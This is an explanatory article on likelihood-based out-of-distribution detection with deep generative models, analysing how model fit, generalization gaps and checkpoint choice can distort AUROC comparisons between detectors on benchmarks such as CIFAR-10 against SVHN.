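# Does Model Fit Distort Comparisons of Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors?

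## How likelihood-based detection works and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. Its usual purpose is safety, because neural networks can give confident wrong answers on inputs unlike their training data. A detector lets a system abstain or hand the case to a person. Likelihood-based detection models the training data directly and needs no labels and no advance examples of the inputs it should reject.

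The field's standard test case pairs two sets of small colour images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, including dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains images of house numbers from Google Street View, at the same size. A generative model is trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs. At test time it receives both CIFAR-10 photographs, which are the in-distribution (ID) data, and SVHN images, which are the OOD data. The detector must flag the SVHN images, a task that a person could do easily.

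### The density model and its likelihood

An image of this size is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. A density model is a function p_θ(x), with adjustable parameters θ, that assigns a density to every such list. Training adjusts θ to raise the average log-likelihood, log p_θ(x), of the training images, or equivalently to lower its negative, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Write P for the true distribution of the ID data. Then

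KL(P‖p_θ) = E_P[−log p_θ(x)] − H(P).

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from P. The last term is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Lowering the expected NLL therefore brings the model closer to P, and "fit" means that closeness. However, the expectation is over all of P, while training uses only a finite sample from it.

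Several families of models supply a likelihood. A normalizing flow, such as Glow or ResFlow, maps the image through an invertible network f to a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian, and gives an exact likelihood by the change-of-variables formula, log p_θ(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a random code and reconstructs it, and yields only a lower bound on the likelihood. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in gradual steps. Its training objective also gives a bound, but *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) uses the standard method of solving a related differential equation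 to compute the likelihood to high accuracy.

Researchers usually report fit in bits per dimension, the NLL in base 2 divided by the number of input values. Lower is better. A model that had learned nothing and assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each colour value would score 8. A score of 3.46 on CIFAR-10 is roughly 10,600 bits per image. Two scores are comparable only if both models received the data in the same format, because a density depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a one-dimensional example in which a simple order-preserving stretch of the axis turns the denser of two points into the sparser one.

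### From a likelihood to a detection score

The basic detector flags an input x as OOD if log p_θ(x) is below a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. A classical result of Neyman and Pearson shows that the best possible test ranks inputs by the ratio of their OOD density to their ID density, but the OOD density is unknown in advance. Järve and colleagues show that if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region where ID data can occur, ranking by ID density alone gives the same order as the ratio and is therefore optimal. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed over the space of images, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

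Any choice of λ trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms. Most papers sidestep the choice and report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives at every threshold. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, write it for the likelihood detector as a probability:

AUROC = Pr[log p_θ(x) > log p_θ(x′)], with x a random ID input and x′ a random OOD input.

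A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier result of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. Reversing the sign would give 0.936, but only someone who knew in advance which OOD data would arrive could choose to do so. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 for Glow on images of pure random noise, where the reversed detector would score 0.

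The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a better model raised every log-likelihood, ID and OOD, by the same amount, the AUROC would not change. Fit affects it only by changing how the ID and OOD scores overlap. Many papers also report FPR@95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Unlike the AUROC, which averages over the whole ROC curve, FPR@95 depends on a single point.

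### Three splits and two kinds of bad fit

A careful experiment divides the ID data into a training split for fitting the model's parameters, a validation split for choices such as when to stop training, and a test split that supplies the ID inputs for the final score. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) divided CIFAR-10 into 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images. They trained for 500,000 steps and then selected the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) with the lowest validation loss.

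Comparing NLL on training and held-out data helps show whether a model underfits or overfits. An underfitting model has not yet learned all the structure it could, and its NLL is high on both. An overfitting model fits its training examples better than new ones from the same distribution. In the classic case, the held-out NLL rises while the training NLL keeps falling. The generalization gap measures this difference as the mean NLL on held-out ID data minus the mean NLL on the training split, and some gap is normal even in a good model.

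Experiments by Järve and colleagues may illustrate both overfitting and underfitting. They trained diffusion models for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on the internal features of a ResNet-18 image classifier rather than on pixels. With CIFAR-100, a hundred-category relative of CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of the test images drifted visibly away from those of the training images, and they suspect overfitting. With ImageNet-200, which is harder and has 200 categories, the model separated ID from similar OOD data at an average AUROC of only 0.522, while a plain Gaussian on the same features reached 0.709. Here they suspect too little capacity or too little training. Both diagnoses are conjectures, but they show why a poor detection score is hard to interpret on its own, since the problem may be likelihood as a criterion or one particular model.

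### The reversal

For a long time the main obstacle seemed to be building a good enough density model. By 2018 such models existed, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested them. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, and separately on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing whose usual OOD partner is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their results, in average bits per dimension, were these:

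| Glow trained on | ID training images | ID test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the OOD set had the higher likelihood, by more than one bit per dimension. For an average SVHN image that comes to about 3,300 bits. Histograms showed the whole OOD distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not account for the averages. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, a third of a bit better than the CIFAR-10 model. The CIFAR-10 model still needed far fewer bits to encode SVHN images than the photographs it was trained on.

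Ordinary differences in fit are small compared with the reversal. The reversal is about fourteen times the generalization gap for CIFAR-10 (0.078 bits) and twenty times the gap for FashionMNIST (0.056 bits). Nalisnick and colleagues shrank Glow to run on a single graphics processor, and the smaller version scored 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for the original. It was 0.11 bits worse, about a tenth of the reversal. On averages alone, differences of this size are too small to create or hide the reversal.

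The team also saw the effect in a PixelCNN and a VAE, and in Glow models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on ImageNet. It persisted over the course of training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed it. However, a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as it should.

Newer model families have the same problem. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and again found a lower NLL for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, a recent way of training continuous normalizing flows, and measured an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.980 with the roles exchanged. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the 150 images their likelihood detector ranked as most clearly OOD were all CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood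 Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, obtained an even lower AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with ResFlow. The table compares these results with older ones, all for the plain likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Work | Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | pixels | 0.083 |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | pixels | 0.083 |
| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | pixels | 0.026 |
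| Bomatter and colleagues | flow matching | pixels | 0.105 |
| Järve and colleagues | diffusion | ResNet-18 features | 0.933 |

The problem does not appear in every setting. In the last row, which uses the features of a trained classifier, the likelihood ranks SVHN correctly, as Ding and colleagues also found. Kim and colleagues rarely met the problem across 47 tabular datasets, but they count a case only when most rival detectors do clearly better than the likelihood. They do not count a dataset on which nearly every method fails, even if the likelihood's AUROC is below 0.5.

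The reversal on the second original pair, FashionMNIST against MNIST, has held up less well. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.880 for ResFlow on this pair, so their model usually assigned higher likelihood to the clothing images, as it should. Their set-up differed from the 2018 one in architecture, and they also enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times. It is unclear which of these changes removed the reversal, and it would be rash to credit better fit.

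### The question

The pixel-based rows of the second table all use the plain likelihood as the detector and the same pair of datasets, yet their AUROCs range from 0.026 to 0.105. This spread hardly matters here because every one of these models fails on this pair, but it matters more when a paper claims that a new score beats an old one by a few hundredths and the two scores come from different models.

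Comparing scores from different papers can reverse the ranking of two detectors. A typicality test flags inputs whose NLL is unusually far from the ID average in either direction. Density of States Estimation (DoSE) combines three statistics of a flow, including the log-likelihood, and flags inputs whose combination is rare in the training data. Bomatter and colleagues ran both on their own model for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and DoSE beat typicality by 0.012 (0.802 to 0.790). Kim and Yoon report 0.887 for typicality on the same pair of datasets. Comparing that score with Bomatter and colleagues' 0.802 for DoSE would put typicality ahead by 0.085.

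The arithmetic generalises. Let A(s, M, D) be the AUROC of score s on model M with ID inputs D, for a fixed OOD set. For two scores s₁ and s₂, each tested in its own setting,

A(s₁, M₁, D₁) − A(s₂, M₂, D₂) = [A(s₁, M₁, D₁) − A(s₂, M₁, D₁)] + [A(s₂, M₁, D₁) − A(s₂, M₂, D₂)].

The first bracket compares the detectors under equal conditions, and the second holds the detector constant and changes everything else. In the example, the first is +0.012 and the second is −0.097, so the change of setting outweighs the change of method and reverses which detector appears better. The split also depends on which model is used to compare the two detectors. Kim and Yoon did not run DoSE, so their results do not show whether its small lead would hold on ResFlow. The −0.097 also does not measure fit alone, because the two models differ in architecture and training recipe as well.

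The inputs D matter because a model may already have trained on them. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as ID data and the test split of another dataset as OOD data. As a check, they also treated the CIFAR-10 test images as OOD. The two CIFAR-10 splits do not really differ in distribution, so the ideal AUROC is 0.5. PixelCNN++ scored 0.506 and Glow scored 0.564. Serrà and colleagues regard both values as close to ideal, which is reasonable compared with an SVHN score of 0.083. But Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-100, a different dataset, was only 0.582, so Glow separated CIFAR-100 from its training images barely better than it separated unseen CIFAR-10 images from them.

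If two detectors are tested on models that differ in fit, or on ID data that one of the models has seen, how much of the difference in their scores is due to the detectors? Fit is a possible confounder here, because it differs between the models and could affect the scores in a way that looks like a difference between the detectors. Whether this happens in a given comparison, and how much, has to be measured.

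Why the reversal occurs is a separate question. Kim and Yoon start from a known identity for the average gap in log-likelihood between ID data P and OOD data Q:

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

A reversal means that this quantity is negative. Perfect fit would remove the second term on the right, but the sum could still be negative if the OOD data had much lower entropy than the ID data, as simple images tend to. Other researchers attribute reversals more to errors in the model's estimate. Whatever the cause, two detectors run on the same reversed model can still be compared fairly, while two detectors run on different models may not be, even on a pair of datasets where the likelihood ranks everything correctly.

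## Measuring fit and calculating how far it can move a detection score

The average gap in log-likelihood between ID and OOD data depends on two entropies and two divergences, and a change in fit can alter both divergences. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write the ID and OOD averages as separate equations, so the size of each effect can be calculated.

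### One equation for each dataset

Let q be the density of the OOD distribution Q. For any input x,

log p_θ(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x) / p_θ(x)].

Averaged over inputs from Q, the first term on the right becomes −H(Q) and the second becomes −KL(Q‖p_θ). The same step with P gives the ID side:

E_P[log p_θ(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p_θ)

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p_θ)

The entropies depend only on the datasets, so model fit affects only the two divergences. Training reduces KL(P‖p_θ), the misfit on ID data. A large KL(Q‖p_θ), the misfit on OOD data, helps the detector, but training cannot target it because Q is unknown during training.

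Since the same p_θ appears in both divergences, any change to the model can change both. Further training normally lowers the ID misfit, which helps detection, but it may also lower the OOD misfit, which hurts detection. For example, a model that learns to predict smooth areas and edges from photographs will also predict them better in images of house numbers. The equations do not determine which effect is larger.

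Nobody knows the entropies of these image sets, so the divergences can't be measured exactly, but a second model can provide a lower limit. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, the Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, so the entropy of SVHN can't be higher than that, apart from sampling error. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 bits for the same images, so its OOD misfit was at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. For MNIST test images, a Glow trained on MNIST needed 1.262 bits per dimension and one trained on FashionMNIST needed 1.833, so the FashionMNIST model's OOD misfit was at least 0.571 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST models both fit the OOD data badly, as a detector requires, but the lower entropy of the simpler OOD images outweighed this misfit.

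Several results support the role of entropy. Serrà and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between estimates of an image's complexity and its likelihood. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to OOD images from SVHN, which raises their entropy, and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 colour levels. ID fit cannot explain this rise, because the model and the ID images stayed the same. But noisy SVHN images are also less like anything the model has learned, so the OOD misfit probably rose as well, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of entropy.

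A good ID fit also implies little about the OOD fit. Suppose a model is perfect except that it reserves a thousandth of its probability for the OOD data: p_θ = 0.999 P + 0.001 Q. Its ID misfit is then at most −log₂ 0.999, or 0.0014 bits for a whole image, which is too small for any benchmark to detect. Its OOD misfit is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits an image. If the entropy of the OOD data is more than 10 bits an image below that of the ID data, the OOD data get the higher average log-likelihood. If the model matched P exactly, and P and Q did not overlap, the OOD misfit would be infinite and detection would be perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the reversal mainly to entropy, but they accept that real models never show this infinite misfit and that poor fit may therefore be part of the cause. The calculations that follow cover only differences in fit that are visible on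 ID data, so they cannot rule out errors elsewhere as a cause of the reversal.

### What scoring training images adds

Both equations describe averages over fresh data. Training images are a special case, because training adjusted θ to suit them in particular. With G for the generalization gap, the mean log-likelihood on the training split is

−H(P) − KL(P‖p_θ) + G.

G affects only the ID scores. Changing the model can move the ID and OOD scores together, but replacing held-out ID images with training images leaves every OOD score unchanged. A positive gap therefore always shifts the average difference in a way that makes the detector look better.

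For the two original Glow models, the sizes are as follows.

| | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | FashionMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap, bits per dimension | 0.078 | 0.056 |
| Generalization gap, bits per image | 240 | 44 |
| Reversal on held-out ID data, bits per dimension | 1.075 | 1.125 |
| Reversal on held-out ID data, bits per image | 3,302 | 882 |
| Gap as a share of the reversal | 7% | 5% |

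The reversal shrinks from 1.075 to 0.997 bits per dimension when CIFAR-10 training images are the ID data, so the gap reduces the reversal instead of causing it. The gap of 240 bits per image is small only relative to the 3,302-bit difference here. Many OOD sets are much closer to the ID data than SVHN is, and for those sets a gap of the same size can account for most of the difference a detector appears to find.

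### From bits to AUROC

An average difference does not determine an AUROC, which also depends on how widely the scores vary from image to image. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem consider the difference Z = log p_θ(Y) − log p_θ(X) for a random ID input X and an independent OOD input Y. The detector ranks the pair wrongly when Z is positive. The variance σ² of Z is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. If the mean μ of Z is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

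Pr(Z > 0) ≥ 1 − σ²/μ².

So when the averages are reversed by a large amount relative to the spread, most pairs are ranked wrongly. The inequality holds for any score distribution with finite variance, but the bound is loose because it is so general.

Normally distributed scores allow an exact answer. Write L_P and L_Q for the mean NLL on the ID and OOD data, and s_P and s_Q for the standard deviations. Z is then normal too, and

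AUROC = Φ( (L_Q − L_P) / √(s_P² + s_Q²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

This example assumes that NLL is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension on every dataset, although neither the normal shape nor the 0.5 was measured. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the formula gives an AUROC of Φ(−1.52), or 0.064. Chebyshev's inequality, with the same mean and standard deviation values, guarantees only that the AUROC is below 0.43. The published AUROC for Glow on this pair is also 0.064. This match makes 0.5 a plausible order of magnitude but does not confirm it, because the published value may come from a different trained model and other combinations of mean and spread would fit it equally well.

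A hypothetical OOD set that closely resembles CIFAR-10 might average 3.50 bits per dimension. Held-out CIFAR-10 images average 3.464, so the difference is 0.036 bits and the AUROC is 0.52. Training images average 3.386, so with the same model and detector the difference is 0.114 bits and the AUROC is 0.56. The generalization gap accounts for 0.078 of those 0.114 bits, so about two thirds of the apparent detection is unrelated to the OOD data.

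The table repeats the calculation for other OOD means, all under the same assumptions. Only the SVHN mean is a measured value.

| Mean of the OOD set, bits per dimension | AUROC with held-out ID images | AUROC with training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| 3.50 | 0.520 | 0.564 |
| 4.00 | 0.776 | 0.807 |
| 5.00 | 0.985 | 0.989 |

The gap affects the AUROC most near chance and hardly at all for OOD sets that are easy to detect. With a common standard deviation s, a gap of G raises the AUROC by at most about 0.28 × G/s, so a gap in bits means little without the spread. Under the assumed standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a gap of 0.018 bits can raise an AUROC near chance by 0.01, and papers often report improvements of about that size. The AUROCs themselves depend on the assumed spread, but the gap consistently accounts for about two thirds of the higher AUROC's excess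 over chance. For the similar set, the AUROCs become 0.54 and 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.25 bits, and 0.51 and 0.53 with 1.0 bits.

### Training images against test images

A direct way to measure this effect is to run the detector with ID training images as the in-distribution data and ID test images in place of the OOD data. If the dataset's creators split it at random, both sets come from the same distribution and the AUROC should be 0.5. Anything above that reflects the model's exposure to the training images. In the worked example, the expected value is Φ(0.078/0.707), or 0.54.

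Sampling noise alone can cause some deviation from 0.5. With m images on one side and n on the other, the standard error at chance is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), or about 0.004 for 10,000 images on each side. With samples of that size, Serrà and colleagues' 0.506 for PixelCNN++ would be hard to distinguish from 0.5, but their 0.564 for Glow would be clearly different. So on the same dataset, exposure mattered for Glow but hardly at all for PixelCNN++.

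The control also allows a rough correction. If all the scores are normal with a common spread, then the values of Φ⁻¹(AUROC) add up:

Φ⁻¹(training vs OOD) = Φ⁻¹(training vs test) + Φ⁻¹(test vs OOD).

Serrà and colleagues' Glow scored 0.582 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 training images. The corresponding value is 0.207, and subtracting the control's 0.161 leaves 0.046, or an AUROC of 0.52 for held-out images. This estimate relies on assumptions that nobody has checked for their model, and scoring the held-out images would be better. Still, it is close to the imaginary example with an OOD mean of 3.50, so that example is plausible.

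Privacy researchers use the same test, which they call a membership inference attack, to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first such attacks on generative models and used them to detect overfitting as well as to recognise training inputs. The simplest attack, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) credits to Yeom and colleagues, labels an example a member if its loss is below a threshold. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the threshold to the log-likelihood. That attack is the basic likelihood detector with "member" in place of "in-distribution", and its AUROC on training and test images is the control described here. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) notes that severely overfitted models are highly susceptible to these attacks,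 so the attack statistic can also measure memorization in rectified flows, a recent family of flow models.

A model can have memorized some of its training data even if the result is near 0.5. The control compares different images, whose likelihoods vary greatly for reasons unrelated to training, and this variation can hide a modest effect of exposure. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that many independently trained models give the highest density to the visually simplest CIFAR-10 test images, those with smooth backgrounds and few fine details. The same training image was also the least likely under all of the paper's base models.

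Stronger methods compare results for the same image between models trained with it and models trained without it. The likelihood-ratio attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) trains several "shadow" models, some with a given example and some without it. It fits a normal distribution to the example's losses in each group, then judges which distribution better matches the loss under the model being attacked. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) uses a similar idea to score memorization. It splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine at a time, and repeats the procedure ten times with new splits. It then compares an image's log-probability under models trained with it and models trained without it. For a VAE on CIFAR-10, the median difference was 97 in natural-log units, which is about 140 bits per image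 or 0.046 bits per dimension. Individual values ranged from about −180 to 900.

In their MNIST experiment, the average training and test losses showed no visible gap at the lower of two learning rates, yet some images still had high memorization scores. One of them had a log-probability of about −178 when it was left out of training, which made it an extreme outlier, and about −97 when it was included, which was typical of its digit. A few images like this barely change an AUROC computed over thousands, so the control is usually adequate for comparing detectors, though not for studying the rare images themselves.

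Near-duplicates between the training and test splits cause a different problem by pulling the control towards 0.5. A test image with a near-copy in the training split also benefits from training, so the two splits look more alike than they should. Van den Burg and Williams note that commonly used datasets contain many near-duplicates.

The control can also be exactly 0.5 when the two sets of scores have equal means but different spreads. Suppose training and test NLLs are normally distributed around the same mean, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 bits per dimension. The likelihood detector scores 0.5, but a detector that ranks images by how far their NLL is from the mean scores (2/π) arctan(0.6/0.4), or 0.63. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test like this. Each detector in a comparison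 therefore needs its own control, run with its own score.

Exposure does not always matter for such a detector. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) takes the reference mean for its typicality score from validation data, because taking it from training data made a negligible difference in earlier experiments.

### Held-out NLL against the best published value

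The training-versus-test control cannot detect underfitting, because a model that has learned nothing scores training and test images alike and so gets the ideal result of 0.5. Detecting underfitting requires comparing the model's NLL on held-out ID data with the best value published for the same architecture.

The outside reference is necessary because an NLL is the sum of the data's entropy and the model's misfit, and only the sum is observable. *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (de Bruin, 2024) points out that a flattened learning curve alone cannot show whether the model has come close to the true density or has reached the limit of what it can represent. De Bruin addressed this by training flows on artificial data with a known density. The true density of photographs is not available, so the practical substitute is another model's result.

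The smaller Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* is worse than the original's 3.35 by 0.11 bits per dimension, or roughly 350 bits an image, which is more than the model's generalization gap. The network had 3 blocks of 8 coupling layers (the invertible steps that make up such a flow) and was trained for 100,000 steps of 32 images, or about 64 passes through 50,000 training images. *Fast Flow Reconstruction via Robust Invertible nxn Convolution* (2019), which kept Glow's network structure but replaced one component, used 32 steps of flow at each of 3 levels. Too little capacity, too little training and the regularization could each have contributed to the smaller Glow's shortfall, but the NLL is not enough to tell which did.

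The published value must refer to the same kind of data and the same quantity:

- **Colour depth:** *Glow* (2018) also reports 1.67 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, but for images reduced to 5 bits per colour value. Beside that figure, a sound 8-bit model would appear to be a disaster.
- **Coordinates:** Some papers report log-likelihoods after a logit transformation of the pixel values. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) warns that these are not directly comparable across methods, and reran the experiments of an earlier flow to obtain bits per dimension.
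- **Exact value or bound:** A VAE's lower bound on the likelihood gives an NLL that is too high, so a difference from an exact model may reflect the looseness of the bound.

Matching the benchmark can also take a lot of training. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that reaching benchmark-level likelihoods usually takes several million iterations, which can last a week, a month or longer, although its own method needed only about 300,000 on ImageNet. Many detection papers will therefore use models that fall short of the best published fit, and a shortfall doesn't imply carelessness. Readers do need to know the shortfall, especially when a comparison uses models with different shortfalls for two detectors.

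Converting a shortfall into AUROC is harder than converting a generalization gap, because a better model also changes the OOD scores. Take the imaginary OOD set at 3.50 again and suppose that the smaller Glow improved to 3.35 on held-out CIFAR-10. If the OOD mean stayed at 3.50, the AUROC would rise from 0.52 to 0.58. If the OOD mean fell by as much as the ID mean, the AUROC would not change, and if it fell further, the AUROC would drop. In the 2018 experiments, the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN stayed roughly constant during training, which suggests that the two mostly moved together. A shortfall in NLL shows that fit could have affected a comparison, but determining the size and direction of the effect requires scoring the OOD data with the better model.

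A good held-out NLL does not rule out other problems. The model may fit its training images better than fresh ones, so the training-versus-test control is still needed. Even the best published model may be far from the true distribution. Mean NLL also does not measure spread, which affects AUROC. Two models could both average 3.464 bits on CIFAR-10 and 4.00 on some OOD set, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other. Under the normal formula, their AUROCs would be 0.78 and 0.90.

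The model with the best likelihood is not necessarily the best detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class of ID data, that gave the ID data a high likelihood. When the researchers degraded the model by moving its covariances towards the identity matrix, OOD detection improved at every step.

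## Choosing how long to train

Two models of the same design can differ in fit because one trained for longer. Researchers usually save several checkpoints during training and have to pick one as the detector. The obvious choice is the checkpoint with the lowest NLL on held-out ID data, but in some experiments a much earlier one detects OOD inputs better. In others, detection keeps improving long into training.

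### How the likelihoods move during training

Early in training, a model mostly learns structure that many datasets share, so the log-likelihoods of the training images, the held-out ID images and the OOD images can all rise. Later, it increasingly learns details specific to the training images, so the training log-likelihood keeps rising while the held-out log-likelihood levels off and may eventually fall.

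If the spread of NLLs in each set stays constant, the AUROC falls whenever the mean NLL drops more on the OOD data than on the held-out ID data. The numbers below are invented, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for every set at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Training NLL | Held-out ID NLL | OOD NLL | AUROC with held-out ID images | AUROC with training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
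| Middle | 3.70 | 3.80 | 4.50 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Late | 3.40 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 0.760 | 0.921 |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the held-out NLL improves by 0.2, but the OOD NLL improves by 0.5 and the AUROC drops. Stopping at the lowest held-out NLL would therefore select the middle checkpoint, which is a worse detector than the early one. By the late checkpoint, the model is overfitting and the held-out NLL is worse than at the middle checkpoint. A researcher who used training images as the ID data would measure an AUROC of 0.921 at both the early and late checkpoints and miss the decline.

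In theory, the best model of the ID data need not be the best detector. The Neyman–Pearson ideal is the ratio of the ID density P(x) to the OOD density Q(x). Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, adapt an argument from earlier work that where P and Q overlap, a model with density proportional to P(x)/Q(x) can detect better than a perfect model of P. Such a model fits P imperfectly because it gives too little density to ID inputs that resemble the OOD data. An early checkpoint could therefore beat a late one, but the argument gives no reason to expect early checkpoints to be close to P(x)/Q(x), because that ratio depends on OOD data that training never uses.

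### A flow whose AUROC peaks early

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) gives the clearest example of a decline. Cook et al. trained a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 to a validation accuracy of 92.1% and froze it. For each image, they took the 512 activations of the layer before the output and scaled them to unit length. They then trained a 10-block Glow on these feature vectors, without class labels, and flagged inputs with low density as OOD. The ID scores came from CIFAR-10 validation images and the OOD scores from SVHN.

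The flow's AUROC fell from 0.961 at epoch 0 to 0.844 at epoch 999. The first value matches the paper's main-table result for a flow trained for one epoch, so "epoch 0" probably means the end of the first pass through the data. Under the normal formula, the distance between the ID and OOD means shrank from 1.76 to 1.01 times the combined spread √(s_P² + s_Q²), a drop of more than 40%.

The likelihoods of the training, validation and SVHN features all rose over this period. The training and validation distributions moved apart, while the ID and SVHN distributions overlapped more. As training continued, the losses on the ID and OOD test data both fell, but the AUROC peaked early and then declined. According to Cook and colleagues, the best number of epochs is far smaller than the number at which the validation loss starts to rise, and it depends on the OOD dataset, the flow architecture and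 the classifier. They call training for so few epochs "under-training" to distinguish it from ordinary early stopping.

They also stress overfitting, and argue that the generalization gap directly affects how well the detector separates validation data from OOD data. Overfitting in the classic sense can't explain the start of the decline, because the validation loss was still falling then. More likely, the OOD features gained likelihood faster than the validation features, or the scores spread out. Overfitting may well have added to the decline later, but AUROC values for only two epochs are too few to show how much each contributed.

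The drop is large compared with the variation between the paper's own results. Three of its tables give an SVHN score for what appears to be the same set-up, and the values are 0.961, 0.965 and 0.970. The fall of 0.117 is more than ten times that range, although it comes from a single flow. It's also large enough to reverse the paper's main comparison on SVHN:

| Detector, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC |
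|---|---|
| Flow on features, one epoch | 0.961 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.886 |
| ODIN | 0.875 |
| Energy score | 0.871 |
| Flow on features, epoch 999 | 0.844 |

Changing how long the flow trains moves it from first place to last but does not affect the three rival methods, because they compute their scores from the classifier itself.

### Whether the one-epoch rule used OOD data

Cook and colleagues trained every flow in their results for one epoch. They say the method needs no exposure to OOD data and therefore avoids researcher bias in the choice of OOD samples. This is true of the flow's parameters but doubtful for the training length. The validation loss kept improving well past the AUROC peak, so choosing by ID data alone would have led to longer training. The reason to stop early came from an AUROC curve, and the curve in the paper uses SVHN. SVHN is also one of the two OOD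 sets in the results on which the flow beats every rival.

The one-epoch rule has some support. The researchers did not tune the number of epochs separately for each OOD set, and they chose a single epoch to keep evaluations consistent across models and datasets. One is also the smallest whole number of epochs, which leaves little room to tune it. The rule carried over to a second ID dataset, ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand categories of photographs. Against images of textures, a flow on ResNet50 features scored 0.982, while ReAct, the best competing method, scored 0.904. However, the paper does not say whether anyone had looked at the texture scores during training. On iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, the same flow scored 0.818 and ReAct scored 0.964.

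The amount of training in one epoch also differs between datasets. ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and the learning rate for ImageNet-1k was ten times lower.

SVHN results helped determine how long the flow was trained, so its score on SVHN may be biased upward. CIFAR-10 comparisons with other photo datasets are less exposed to this problem, and the flow doesn't lead on those. ODIN beat it by 0.951 to 0.926 on Places365, a set of scenes, and by 0.952 to 0.932 on CelebA. The energy score beat it by 0.884 to 0.859 on CIFAR-100. This pattern doesn't prove selection bias, since SVHN also looks less like CIFAR-10 than these datasets do. Estimating the bias would require the AUROC at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which the paper doesn't report.

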